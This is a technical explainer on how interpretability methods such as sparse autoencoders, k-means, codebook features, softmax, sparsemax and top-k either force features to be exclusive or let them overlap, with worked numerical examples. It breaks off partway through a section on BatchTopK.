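# Exclusive versus Overlapping Features in Interpretability Methods

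## What does it mean for features to exclude one another or to overlap?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network represents. Each layer of a network computes a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, for each input, which may be a whole image, one location in an image, or a token (a word or piece of a word). Single numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things (Shu, Wu and colleagues, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are properties of the input, such as "this text is about tennis", that the network represents across many numbers.

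Most methods for finding features start from the same picture, in which an activation is a sum of reusable parts:

x ≈ Dz

Here x is the activation. D is the *dictionary*, a set of vectors, each with as many entries as x. The *code* z has one number per dictionary vector, giving the amount of that vector in the sum. If the third entry of z is 2, the seventh is 0.5 and the rest are zero, the method rebuilds x as twice the third dictionary vector plus half of the seventh. Each entry of z is a *latent*, and a latent is "on" when its value is above zero. A latent is part of the method, so it might not match a feature, which is part of the network.

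Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) use the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" as an example in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. A good representation of the headline should reveal, among other things, that it is about tennis, names Djokovic, names Nadal, and describes a championship match. If a method lets several latents be active at once, each of these properties can have its own latent, and the features overlap. The features are exclusive if only one latent can be active, in which case that latent must represent either a single property or the whole combination.

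### Sparse autoencoders

The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a larger one, is the method that comes up most often in recent work on language models. Its encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero, which gives the code z. Its decoder multiplies z by the dictionary and adds its own offset, which gives the rebuilt activation x̂. Training adjusts both the encoder and the decoder to reduce the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between x and x̂.

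The dictionary usually holds far more vectors than the activation has numbers, because network layers seem to represent more features than they have dimensions (*superposition*). *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million latents trained on activations from GPT-4. An autoencoder that could use that many latents at once could copy its input without separating the features. So SAEs are also trained for *sparsity*, meaning that only a few latents are on for any one input. The usual measure is L0, the average number of latents on per input.

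SAEs commonly get sparsity in one of two ways. An L1 SAE adds a penalty to the training loss proportional to the sum of the latent values. A top-k SAE keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the others to zero, with no penalty in the loss.

### How strictly a method limits its code

Sparsity is only one kind of limit on z. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that several popular ways of extracting concepts from image classifiers all minimise the same reconstruction error and differ in what they allow D and z to be. The rules for z run roughly from strict to loose:

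| Rule for the code | Typical method | Can two latents be on together? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one latent on | k-means clustering | No |
| Values share a fixed total | Softmax layer | Yes, but a larger share for one leaves less for the rest |
| At most k latents on | Top-k SAE | Yes, if both rank among the k largest |
| Penalty on the total | L1 SAE | Yes, at a cost in the training loss |
| Independent switches | Sigmoid concept layer | Yes, both fully |

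K-means sorts activations into clusters and replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster. The centres form the dictionary, and the code is *one-hot*, meaning that it has a single 1 and the rest are zeros. Fel and colleagues object that such a code cannot express a composition of concepts. In their tests of the image network ResNet50 on ten ImageNet classes, k-means had a relative reconstruction error of 0.66, against 0.57 for non-negative matrix factorisation, which lets any number of latents add up. But the k-means concepts changed less when they repeated the extraction on different subsets of the data (0.08 against 0.14 on their instability score).

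The softmax and sigmoid rows matter mostly for *concept bottlenecks*. In the original design, from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), a network first predicts human-named concepts such as "bone spurs" and then uses only those concepts to compute its answer, such as the severity of arthritis. The code is learned from labelled examples rather than by reconstructing x, but *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) shows that this design fits much the same template, with the concept layer's weights as the dictionary. Most versions pass each concept score through a sigmoid, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. A softmax turns all the scores into shares of one total. In this report, "softmax bottleneck" means a concept layer with a softmax, not the rank limit of a language model's output layer, which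 has the same name.

The designs differ in when latents compete, which the table doesn't show. In a top-k SAE or a softmax layer, they compete on every input, because whether a latent is on, or how large its share is, depends on the scores of the others. In an L1 SAE, they compete during training. Once training ends, the encoder computes each latent from the activation alone. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains how this affects the shape of the features each design can find. An L1 latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so an L1 SAE suits concepts that a flat boundary can separate. A top-k latent fires within a region whose edges depend on the other latents' scores, so a top-k SAE suits concepts that differ in angle, provided that each concept needs about the same number of latents.

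### Exclusive in the world, in the network or in the method

If two latents never fire together, the properties they represent may never occur together in the data. Or the properties may occur together, but the network stores them as alternatives. It is also possible that the method does not allow both latents to fire at once. These are different claims, but people easily confuse them.

A single token cannot be both "Monday" and "Tuesday", so the data exclude that combination. But this depends on how much text an activation covers, because a sentence can mention both days. Researchers can also impose exclusion when they build artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from known features arranged in trees and allows at most one child of each parent to fire at a time, to imitate pairs like "dog" and "bird" under "animal".

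The days of the week exclude one another, but a network need not represent them as seven separate on-off features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange them in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to do arithmetic on weekdays. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) moved activations step by step from the centre of the "Wednesday" tokens towards "Thursday", and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. So the network can process a state between two days, although each of these tokens names only one day. A one-hot method with a latent for each day would describe the data correctly but would not capture the circular arrangement.

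A property of the method can also be mistaken for a property of the network. A small SAE may have a latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text), while a larger one has separate latents for base64 letters and base64 digits, and no general latent. This split is poor evidence that the network lacks a general base64 feature. Dorrell (2026) argues in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that the training objective favours the split even where the network does represent the broader category. The argument is mathematical and concerns ideal solutions under an L1 penalty, so it can't establish that any given network has the general feature.

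### Three colours and three shapes

If each image shows a single object that is red, green or blue and is a circle, a square or a triangle, a one-hot code needs nine latents, one for each pairing of colour and shape. An overlapping code needs six, one for each colour and one for each shape, and two of them are on for every image. The gap grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with three values each need 30 overlapping latents or 59,049 one-hot ones. The neuroscientist Simon Thorpe used coloured shapes to compare codes of this kind in 1989, and *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) applied the comparison to artificial networks.

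If the training images contain no red squares, the one-hot method has no activations from which to learn a "red square" vector. When it is later given a red square, it has to use an existing latent, such as "red circle" or "blue square", and gets one of the two properties wrong. The six-latent method learns red from circles and triangles, and square from green and blue squares, so it can represent a red square by turning on both latents and adding their vectors.

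This works only if the network builds its activations by addition, so that the activation for a red square is a red part plus a square part. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proves that, when this condition holds, a linear classifier can get every unseen combination right after seeing each value in just two combinations. With three colours and three shapes, the classifier would see six pairings and could get the other three right.

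In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what a network's activations must look like if classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts are to work on all of them. They show that the activations must be a sum of parts, one for each concept, with the parts for different concepts at right angles. The theorem rests on idealised assumptions, such as that retraining on a different valid set of combinations leaves the predictions unchanged. Real image models (CLIP, SigLIP and DINO) partially meet the condition, and the closer they come to it, the better they do on unseen combinations. The six-latent code therefore transfers as well as the network's own additive structure allows.

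When more than one latent can be on, the nine-latent code has its own advantage, because it shows which color goes with which shape. For an image of a red circle and a blue square, it turns on exactly those two pairings. The six-latent code turns on red, blue, circle and square, just as it would for a blue circle and a red square. Olah also warns about *probes*, the simple classifiers that researchers train to test whether an activation contains some property. A linear probe for "red" would succeed on the nine-latent code by adding up the three red latents, even though that code has no feature for red.

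### Scoring recovery when the truth is known

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers often test a method on synthetic activations. They make these activations by adding up directions they have chosen, train the method on the activations, and check whether it finds the directions.

The basic score is the *cosine similarity* between a dictionary vector and a true direction, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) scores a whole dictionary by pairing latents with true features one to one, to maximize total similarity, and averaging the similarity over the pairs. Because the pairing is one to one, copies of the same latent can't all be matched to the same feature.

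A latent's dictionary vector can point in the right direction even when the latent fires at the wrong times, so an *F1 score* also measures how accurately the latent fires. Precision is the fraction of the latent's firings that occur when the true feature is present. Recall is the fraction of the true feature's appearances on which the latent fires. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

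The colours and shapes example shows what these scores measure. Assume that the six true directions are equally long and at right angles, and that all nine pairings are equally common. The "red circle" vector lies midway between red and circle, so its cosine similarity to each is about 0.71, and the MCC of the nine-latent dictionary is also 0.71. The latent fires on a third of red images and on no others, so for red its precision is 1, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.5. The six-latent dictionary can score 1 on all these measures. Both dictionaries reconstruct all nine activations perfectly, so reconstruction error does not distinguish them. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input could reconstruct any activation exactly and reveal no structure.

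Peng and colleagues call such a merged vector a "sidewalktree", a word someone might coin if they had only ever seen trees next to sidewalks. If two features always occur together in the data, no scoring rule or architecture will separate them, because the data has no examples of one without the other.

SAEs can also reconstruct data well but recover few of the true directions in less extreme cases. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 true directions in a 100-dimensional space, about 20 of them active at a time. Three kinds of SAE explained 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, while a top-k SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the two set-ups.

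SynthSAEBench is larger, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The best type of SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88 there, compared with 0.97 for probes that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on the true labels of the 4,096 most frequent features. The SAEs therefore missed some information that was present in the activations. Part of the shortfall is by design, because these SAEs had only 4,096 latents and were expected to mix some features. When the features varied more in strength, MCC rose but F1 fell for every SAE tested.

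Both scores assume that a feature is a single direction. The circle of weekdays has no single direction to compare with, so a method could do well on these benchmarks and still break up that kind of structure.

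## What happens when one label must describe several causes at once?

A one-hot code gives each activation a single label, so it works best when each input contains one thing worth labelling. The usual way to learn the labels is k-means clustering:

1. Pick K starting vectors, for example K activations chosen at random. These are the cluster centres.
2. Assign each activation to its nearest centre.
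3. Move each centre to the average of the activations in its cluster.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no activation changes cluster.

Steps 2 and 3 never increase the total squared distance between the activations and their centres, so the procedure always converges, though not always to the best clustering. *Vector quantization* uses the same idea to compress data. It replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, the *codebook*, and stores only that entry's number.

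Mixture models give each activation a probability of belonging to each cluster, rather than assigning it to one. Because these probabilities add up to 1, *A Multiple Cause Mixture Model for Unsupervised Learning* (Saund, 1995) groups mixture models with k-means as "single cause" models. Mixtures of factor analyzers make the same assumption, although each of their clusters has its own directions of variation. If a mixture model gives "red" and "circle" a probability of 50% each, it treats them as equally likely to be the activation's only cause and cannot represent that both produced it.

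### The bars problem

*Forming sparse representations by local anti-Hebbian learning* (Földiák, 1990) introduced the classic test of this limitation. Each image is an 8-by-8 grid of pixels, where each of 16 possible lines, eight horizontal and eight vertical, appears independently with probability 1/8. A pixel is black if any line runs through it, so a crossing is no darker than the rest of the line. The learner must work out from the images alone that they consist of lines.

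An image contains two lines on average. The chance that it contains none is (7/8)^16, or about 12%. The chance that it contains exactly one is 16 × 1/8 × (7/8)^15, or about 27%. The other 61% of images contain two or more lines, so a label that names only one line cannot fully describe them.

Suppose a k-means learner has 16 centres, one for each line, and receives an image with one row and one column. The image has 15 black pixels. The nearest centre covers eight of them and gets the other seven wrong. The learner can only remove this error by using a separate centre for that combination, and the 16 lines can produce 65,026 different images. Even 697 centres, enough for every image with up to three lines, would leave out about 13% of the images the learner receives, whereas 16 units that can be on together cover all of them.

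The combinations are also harder to learn because each one is rare. A given line appears in one in eight images, but a given set of three lines appears without any others in only about one in 2,900.

Földiák's solution was a network of 16 units that can fire together but inhibit one another. The inhibition between two units grows if they fire together more often than independent units would. Each unit also adjusts its threshold until it fires on about one image in eight. The competition between units discourages redundancy but still allows a row unit and a column unit to fire for the same image.

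### How several causes can share an image

Saund objected that pressure towards few active units only suits data in which causes are rare. He made a second version of the test in which each line appears with probability 0.625, so that an average image has ten lines and only about 14% of its pixels stay white. He put no sparsity pressure in his model. Instead, he built in a rule for how causes combine:

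r = 1 − (1 − m₁c₁)(1 − m₂c₂)(1 − m₃c₃)…

Here r is the predicted probability that a pixel is black, m is the activity of a unit (between 0 and 1), and c is the strength with which that unit predicts black at that pixel. With this rule, called *noisy-or*, Saund's model found all 16 lines in both versions of the test. A learner can therefore recover independent causes without assuming that they are rare, although it helped a lot that the rule matched the way Saund had drawn the images.

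The units in this model still compete, even though any number of them can be on. Saund gives an example with three pixels, of which the first two are black and the third is white. If the only available unit predicts black for all three, its best activity is 2/3, a compromise between two correct pixels and one wrong one. If a second unit predicts exactly the right pattern, the best activity of the first unit drops to zero. The right activity for one unit thus depends on which other units are available, and Saund had to search for the best set of activities for every image. When he tried to compute them in a single forward pass, the estimates were so poor that the model failed to find the causes. (The encoder of a sparse autoencoder is also a single forward pass, though it works with sums and not with noisy-or.)

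Another of Saund's data sets has the same structure as the coloured shapes. Each image has a black rectangle in one of three positions on the left and another in one of three positions on the right. A one-hot code needs nine centres to describe the nine possible images, while an overlapping code needs six units. Principal components analysis, which adds components together freely, rebuilt all nine images perfectly from four components and an average image, but those components did not separate the left side from the right. In a sum, one component's mistake can cancel another's, so there is little penalty when a component extends into the half of the image it does not describe. Saund replaced the sum with a rule under which the model makes a neutral prediction, which counts as an error, when units make conflicting predictions about a pixel. His model then found the six units from a random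 start, even when he flipped 10% of the pixels. Recovering the causes therefore depends on how the latents combine as well as on whether they can overlap.

Dayan and Zemel (1995), in *Competition and Multiple Cause Models*, looked for a rule between two extremes, one in which just one cause generates each output and Saund's noisy-or. They thought that noisy-or gave units too little reason to specialise. Goessling and Amit (2014), in *Compact Compositional Models*, write Dayan and Zemel's alternative as

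r = 1 − 1 / (1 + p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + …)

where each p is one unit's own probability that the pixel is black. The formula adds up the units' odds. It gives the probability that some unit turns the pixel on, given that at most one can do so. Each black pixel therefore has exactly one responsible unit, but different pixels in the same image can have different ones. A row and a column can both be on, and they compete only over the pixel where they cross.

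When two units are copies of each other and both give a pixel a probability of 0.5, noisy-or combines them into 0.75, and Dayan and Zemel's rule gives 0.67. A stricter rule takes the maximum, which stays at 0.5, so the second copy adds nothing and the learner gains by using that unit for something else. Lücke and Sahani (2008), in *Maximal Causes for Non-linear Component Extraction*, built a model on this rule and tested it on a smaller bars problem, with ten bars on a 5 by 5 grid, each present with probability 0.2. They counted a run as a success if a different unit was most active for each bar shown alone.

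Three versions of Lücke and Sahani's model succeeded in 81%, 96% and more than 99% of runs. Lücke and Sahani list 69% for Dayan and Zemel's rule and 27% for noisy-or. The ranking fits the idea that more competition over pixels helps, but the comparison is rough. The 69% comes from training on images without overlapping bars, which is an easier task. Lücke and Sahani credit the 27% to Saund, but it does not appear in Saund's paper.

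In one common failure, two units learned the same bar and a third learned a blend of two bars. When Lücke and Sahani gave the model 12 units for the ten bars, all three versions found every bar in all 100 runs, so some of the blending came from having no spare units.

If a neural network's activations are sums, these rules do not carry over to them, because overlapping features would add up, unlike crossing bars. The counting argument against one-hot codes applies to both the bars and the activations.

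### Codebook Features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, put vector quantization inside language models. They took a trained transformer and inserted codebooks after its *attention heads*, which move information between tokens, or after its *MLP blocks*, which process each token separately, or both. At each of these places, the network does the following:

1. It compares the activation with every codebook vector by cosine similarity.
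2. It picks the k most similar vectors.
3. It replaces the activation with the plain sum of those k vectors and passes the sum on.

With k = 1, this is a one-hot code. With a larger k, it resembles a top-k SAE, except that it adds the chosen vectors without scaling them, while a top-k SAE multiplies each one by a coefficient. Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned the whole network on its usual task, next-token prediction, with an extra loss that kept the codebook vectors close to the activations they replaced.

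To test the method on known features, they generated sequences from a *finite-state machine*, which is always in exactly one of a fixed set of states. The machine had 100 states with two-digit names, and it moved at random from each state to one of ten possible successors. A small transformer read the sequences one digit at a time. Each of its MLP layers had only 128 neurons, fewer than the 786 features, which were the states and the combinations of a state with a following digit.

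With k = 1, many codebook vectors matched single states. They detected those states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron at the same recall. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced one state's vector with another's in the MLP layers, the network's predictions shifted almost entirely to those for the new state. Swapping vectors in a single MLP layer, or in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect.

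A finite-state machine suits a one-hot code unusually well, because the states exclude one another. Yet k = 1 was still costly. Without codebooks, 97% of the transitions in the network's generated sequences were valid. With k = 1 on both the attention heads and the MLP blocks, only 64% were, and this is the network in which Tamkin and colleagues studied the state vectors. The figure rose to 76% with k = 4, 92% with k = 16 and 96% with k = 128, although the size of the codebooks varied as well. (With codebooks on the attention heads alone, k = 1 was enough for 96%.)

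A likely reason is that an activation has to represent more than the current state, even when the data have only one state at a time. In the later layers, different states often shared a codebook vector, and those states tended to have similar next-token predictions. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network was moving from identifying the state to predicting the next token, and one codebook vector has little room to represent both.

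Ordinary text needed larger values of k. These are the results for a 24-layer model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles:

| Network | Codebooks | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | None | 50.5% |
| 410 million parameters | Attention, k = 8 | 46.7% |
| 410 million parameters | Attention, k = 64 | 48.4% |
| 410 million parameters | MLP, k = 100 | 42.5% |
| 410 million parameters | MLP, 16 groups with k = 64 each | 48.5% |
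| 160 million parameters | None | 46.8% |

Using codebooks with k = 8 on the attention heads reduced accuracy about as much as switching to a model less than half the size. The drop was much smaller in a one-layer model of children's stories, where accuracy was 57.9% with codebooks and 59.3% without them.

The MLP blocks were harder to compress, and raising k brought diminishing returns, so Tamkin and colleagues tried *grouped codebooks*. They cut each MLP activation into 16 equal pieces, gave each piece its own smaller codebook, and selected vectors for each piece independently. Grouping multiplies the number of possible combinations. If each of 16 groups had 100 vectors and one was selected per group, 1,600 vectors could produce 100^16 different activations. However, the cuts follow the order of the numbers in the activation, so a group may not correspond to an attribute such as colour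 or shape.

It's also hard to tell how much of the six-point gain came from grouping. The grouped model used 1,024 short vectors per activation, while the ungrouped one used 100 long ones. The grouped model's codebooks also had a learning rate ten times higher, which alone added four to five points for that model. Tamkin and colleagues did not report an ungrouped MLP model with that learning rate.

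Fine-tuning also changes what we can learn from the codebooks about the original network. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the language model and trained only its attention codebooks, accuracy on Wikipedia text fell from 46% to 31%. In the finite-state test, the share of valid transitions fell from 96% to 58%. They did not tune these variants thoroughly, so the gaps may be somewhat too large. But the gaps suggest that the original activations did not fit into a few on-off vectors until fine-tuning changed the network. The method imposed exclusivity on the network, so the result is poor evidence that ordinary language models store features this way.

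The first SAE studies of language models appeared at about the same time, and SAEs have since become the more common tool. Researchers can train an SAE without altering the network. Its latents can also vary in strength, whereas a codebook vector is either on or off, so a graded property such as sentiment has to be spread over several vectors. However, a codebook has no weakly active latents through which information could leak unnoticed, one of the reasons Tamkin and colleagues gave for preferring it.

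### What a single winner makes easy

Codes that select only a few vectors are short. Identifying one vector out of 10,000 takes 14 bits, identifying eight takes 91, and identifying a hundred takes 804. An activation of 1,024 numbers takes 4,096 bits even when rounded to four bits per number.

Codebook vectors are easy to switch on because there is no need to choose how strongly to activate them. Tamkin and colleagues looked for vectors that were active throughout texts on a given topic, then forced those vectors on while the Wikipedia model was writing. By a simple keyword count, 7.5% of its texts mentioned football without any intervention. This rose to 47.5% when they replaced one of the eight active vectors in each relevant codebook with a football vector, and to 95% when they replaced all eight. However, replacing all eight also removes whatever else the corresponding attention heads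 were passing on.

Finally, single winners are easy to count. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, used this to find *circuits*, the sets of components that carry out a particular task in a network. One of their tasks was to complete "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to" with "Sam". For comparison, they made prompts in which a third person gives the model, so that neither name is clearly the right answer. The method has four steps:

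1. Run both kinds of prompt through GPT-2 Small and record the output of every attention head, averaged over the tokens.
2. Train a small SAE, with 200 latents, on the outputs from just ten prompts.
3. For each head and each prompt, keep only the number of the largest latent (the *argmax*).
4. For each head, count the latents that win only on the prompts with a right answer, and divide by the number of different latents that ever win for that head.

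If latents 4, 9 and 17 win for a head on the prompts with an answer, and latents 4 and 20 win on the others, then two of the four latents (9 and 17) are unique to the task and the head scores 0.5. Heads with high scores go into the circuit. A second version counts pairs of winning latents in different heads to find which heads work together.

O'Neill and Bui compared the result with circuits that earlier researchers had worked out for three tasks. Their method ranked the heads better than three existing methods on all three tasks. The version with pairs beat the existing methods on two tasks but lost to one of them on the third, completing the documentation of a Python function. The whole process took less than 15 seconds. The reference circuits also came from interpretability research, so this check is weaker than the one against the finite-state machine, whose states were known exactly.

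Allowing one winner per head is less restrictive than allowing one for the whole network, because GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and their winners can occur in any combination. Within a head, though, the argmax has the same weakness as k-means on the bars. If a head does two things at once and the latent for the task is always the second largest, the count will leave that latent out.

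## How do softmax, sparsemax and top-k make features compete?

An argmax discards every latent except the largest, even if the second is close. Other rules keep the second one too, at full or reduced strength. All of these rules start from *scores*, which the encoder computes from the activation, one per latent. Suppose three latents have scores of 2, 1.8 and −1, meaning strong evidence for two features and some evidence against a third. The table gives the resulting code under five rules, first for these scores and then with the first score raised to 3.

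| Rule | Scores 2, 1.8, −1 | Scores 3, 1.8, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.88, 0.86, 0.27 | 0.95, 0.86, 0.27 |
| Softmax | 0.54, 0.44, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.23, 0.01 |
| Sparsemax | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Top-1 | 2, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Top-2 | 2, 1.8, 0 | 3, 1.8, 0 |

The evidence for the second feature is the same in both columns. Sigmoid and top-2 leave its latent unchanged, softmax cuts it by about half, and sparsemax sets it to zero.

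### Softmax

A sigmoid turns each score a into 1 / (1 + exp(−a)). A softmax instead divides by a total that includes all the scores:

sᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / S, where S = exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + exp(a₃) + …

For the example, the exponentials are 7.39, 6.05 and 0.37, S is 13.81, and the first share is 7.39 / 13.81 = 0.54.

To see how the latents compete, raise one score slightly and follow the shares. Raising aᵢ increases both the top of its own fraction and the total S, so the quotient rule gives

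∂sᵢ/∂aᵢ = (exp(aᵢ) S − exp(aᵢ)²) / S² = sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)

Raising a different score aⱼ changes only the total:

∂sᵢ/∂aⱼ = −exp(aᵢ) exp(aⱼ) / S² = −sᵢsⱼ

The second expression is always negative, so evidence for one concept counts against every other concept. In the example, as the first latent's score rises, its share grows at a rate of 0.249 per unit, while the second share shrinks at 0.235 and the third at 0.014. About 94% of the first latent's gain therefore comes from the second latent. A softmax reduces the largest competing share the most, and that share belongs to the latent most likely to represent something that is actually present.

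Training with labels has the same effect. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) gives the gradient of the usual softmax loss as the shares minus the target. If the label names only the first concept, the gradient is (−0.46, 0.44, 0.03), so a training step raises the first score and lowers the other two, the second more than the third. If the label names both of the first two concepts, the target must split the total between them, for example as (0.5, 0.5, 0).

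The output of a softmax also doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies each exponential by exp(c), which cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. So the scores (7, 6.8, 4) and (−8, −8.2, −11) both give 0.54, 0.44 and 0.03. A sigmoid would put all three concepts above 0.98 in the first case and below 0.001 in the second. A softmax code therefore doesn't show whether all the concepts are present or none are. If all three scores are equal, each latent gets a third, whether the scores are high or low.

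One partial fix is to add a fourth latent, meaning "none of these", with a fixed score of 0. It takes over 99% of the total when the other scores are around −8. But it doesn't help when all three concepts are present, because their high scores still have to share the rest of the total. A sigmoid applies the same idea to one concept at a time. It equals a softmax over two scores, the concept's own and a fixed 0, so each concept competes only against its own absence.

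### Sparsemax

Softmax shares are never exactly zero. Martins and Astudillo designed *sparsemax* to give codes that also add up to 1 but can contain real zeros. It works by finding a threshold:

1. Sort the scores: 2, 1.8, −1.
2. Find how many latents can stay on. The k-th largest stays on if 1 plus k times its score exceeds the sum of the k largest scores. For k = 2, 1 + 2 × 1.8 = 4.6, which exceeds 3.8. For k = 3, 1 + 3 × (−1) = −2, which does not exceed 2.8. So two latents stay on.
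3. Add up the scores of those latents, subtract 1 and divide by their number. The threshold is (3.8 − 1) / 2 = 1.4.
4. Subtract the threshold from every score and set negative results to zero, which gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

Martins and Astudillo define sparsemax as the list of non-negative numbers adding up to 1 that lies closest to the scores. The threshold subtracted from the scores is set so that the positive results add up to 1. Adding a constant to all the scores raises the threshold by the same amount and leaves the output unchanged, so sparsemax, like softmax, can't distinguish "all present" from "none present".

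In sparsemax, if n latents are on, a small increase in one of their scores raises that latent at a rate of 1 − 1/n and lowers each of the other active latents at a rate of 1/n, however strong they are. With two latents on, one loses exactly what the other gains. Latents that are off don't change, so they receive no gradient.

Sparsemax gives a one-hot code when the top score leads the next by 1 or more, so its output depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the example scores by five gives (10, 9, −5), for which sparsemax returns (1, 0, 0) and softmax still returns 0.73 and 0.27 for the first two. Machine learning papers usually describe this scaling with a *temperature*, a number that divides the scores, so multiplying by five means using a temperature of 0.2. Softmax approaches a one-hot code as the temperature approaches zero but never reaches one.

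### Training with one-hot choices

A strict one-hot code is awkward to train because a small change in the scores usually leaves the winner the same. The gradient is then zero, and training gets no information about which way to move. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, get around this with random noise and a temperature:

1. Add noise to each score, computed as −log(−log u) for a random u between 0 and 1.
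2. Divide the results by the temperature.
3. Apply a softmax.

Suppose the noise is 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3. The scores become 2.1, 2.7 and −1.3, so this time the second latent has the highest score. Its share is 0.64 at a temperature of 1 and 0.998 at a temperature of 0.1.

With this kind of noise, the probability that a latent has the largest noisy score equals its softmax share. In the example, this is the first latent 54% of the time and the second 44%. At a low temperature, the code therefore rarely shows two features together even when both are present, and which one it shows can change from one pass to the next.

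Low temperatures also make the gradients noisier, so Jang and colleagues usually started with a high temperature and lowered it during training. In a "straight-through" variant, the network uses the one-hot choice to compute its output and the softer version only to compute the gradient.

Jang and colleagues compared two kinds of layer in models that generate handwritten digits. One had 200 independent on-off units, and the other had 20 groups of ten units with a single winner in each group. The grouped version had the lower loss, 101.5 against 105.0. When the task was to predict the bottom half of a digit from the top half, the independent units did slightly better, with a loss of 58.5 against 59.0. Exclusion within small groups did little harm here, but 20 units were still on for every image, so the layer as a whole was not competing for one winner.

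### Top-k

*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced the top-k rule, and Gao and colleagues later used it for language models. The k latents with the highest scores keep those scores unchanged. Since the values don't have to add up to a fixed total, latents compete only over which of them are on.

In the top-2 example, the third score can rise from −1 to 1.7 with no effect on the code. If it reaches 1.9, the code jumps from (2, 1.8, 0) to (2, 0, 1.9), and the second feature disappears although the evidence for it has not changed. A softmax would have lowered the second latent gradually as the third score rose.

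An L1 penalty has the opposite effect. It lets any number of latents be on but shrinks their values. Take a single latent whose dictionary vector has length 1 and whose correct value is 2. With a penalty of λ per unit, the best value minimises (2 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 2 − λ/2. If λ is 0.4, the latent's value is 1.8. Gao and colleagues looked for this *shrinkage* in trained SAEs by fixing which latents were on and refitting their values to reduce the reconstruction error. The values tended to rise in the L1 SAEs but not in the top-k SAEs.

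Top-k codes can also be nearly empty, unlike softmax codes. If every score is low, the k selected latents have low values too, and Gao and colleagues set any negative values to zero, though they report that the k largest scores are almost always positive. But a code can never have more than k latents on, which is a problem for inputs with many features, and especially for features that often occur together.

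The top-k limit can also cut off a feature that is present to some degree in almost every token. In GPT-2 Small, the two latents that fired most often tracked a token's position. One was stronger later in the text, and the other was stronger earlier. They were active on only about 40% and 35% of tokens, and Gao and colleagues suspect that top-k removed their lower values.

Competition also affects training, because a latent outside the top k gets no gradient from the reconstruction error on that input. A latent that never makes the top k never gets this gradient. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents stopped firing without countermeasures. They reduced the problem by initializing each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its dictionary vector, and by adding a second loss that trains a few hundred inactive latents to reconstruct the error the active ones leave. In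 their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, only 7% ended up inactive. L1 SAEs have inactive latents too, so the top-k rule is not the only cause.

With k = 1, a top-k SAE becomes a form of vector quantization with a free scale. K-means rebuilds an activation as the centre dᵢ of its cluster, while a top-1 SAE rebuilds it as zᵢdᵢ, where zᵢ can be any positive number. (This leaves out the decoder's offset.) If dᵢ has length 1, the squared error is

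‖x − zᵢdᵢ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2zᵢ(x·dᵢ) + zᵢ²

The best scale is zᵢ = x·dᵢ, which leaves an error of ‖x‖² − (x·dᵢ)². The best latent is therefore the one with the largest positive x·dᵢ, and a top-1 rule picks it if the encoder uses the dictionary vectors as its weights. A top-1 SAE groups activations by direction, while k-means groups them by position, so the SAE can represent (1, 0) and (3, 0) perfectly with one latent at two strengths, but k-means needs two centres. The free scale doesn't help with combinations, because the activations for a red circle and a red square point in different directions and still need separate latents.

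### BatchTopK and JumpReLU

Gao and colleagues themselves say that using exactly k latents for every token is "likely suboptimal". Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relax this rule in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. Their method, BatchTopK, keeps the n × k largest scores across a batch of n inputs, so an input can use more or fewer than k latents.

Suppose k = 1 and the batch has two inputs, one with the scores (2, 1.8, −1) and the other with (0.9, 0.4, −0.5). Ordinary top-1 keeps the 2 and the 0.9. BatchTopK keeps the 2 and the 1.8, so the first input gets two latents and the second gets none. Features that occur together in one input can both be on, as long as other inputs in the batch use fewer.

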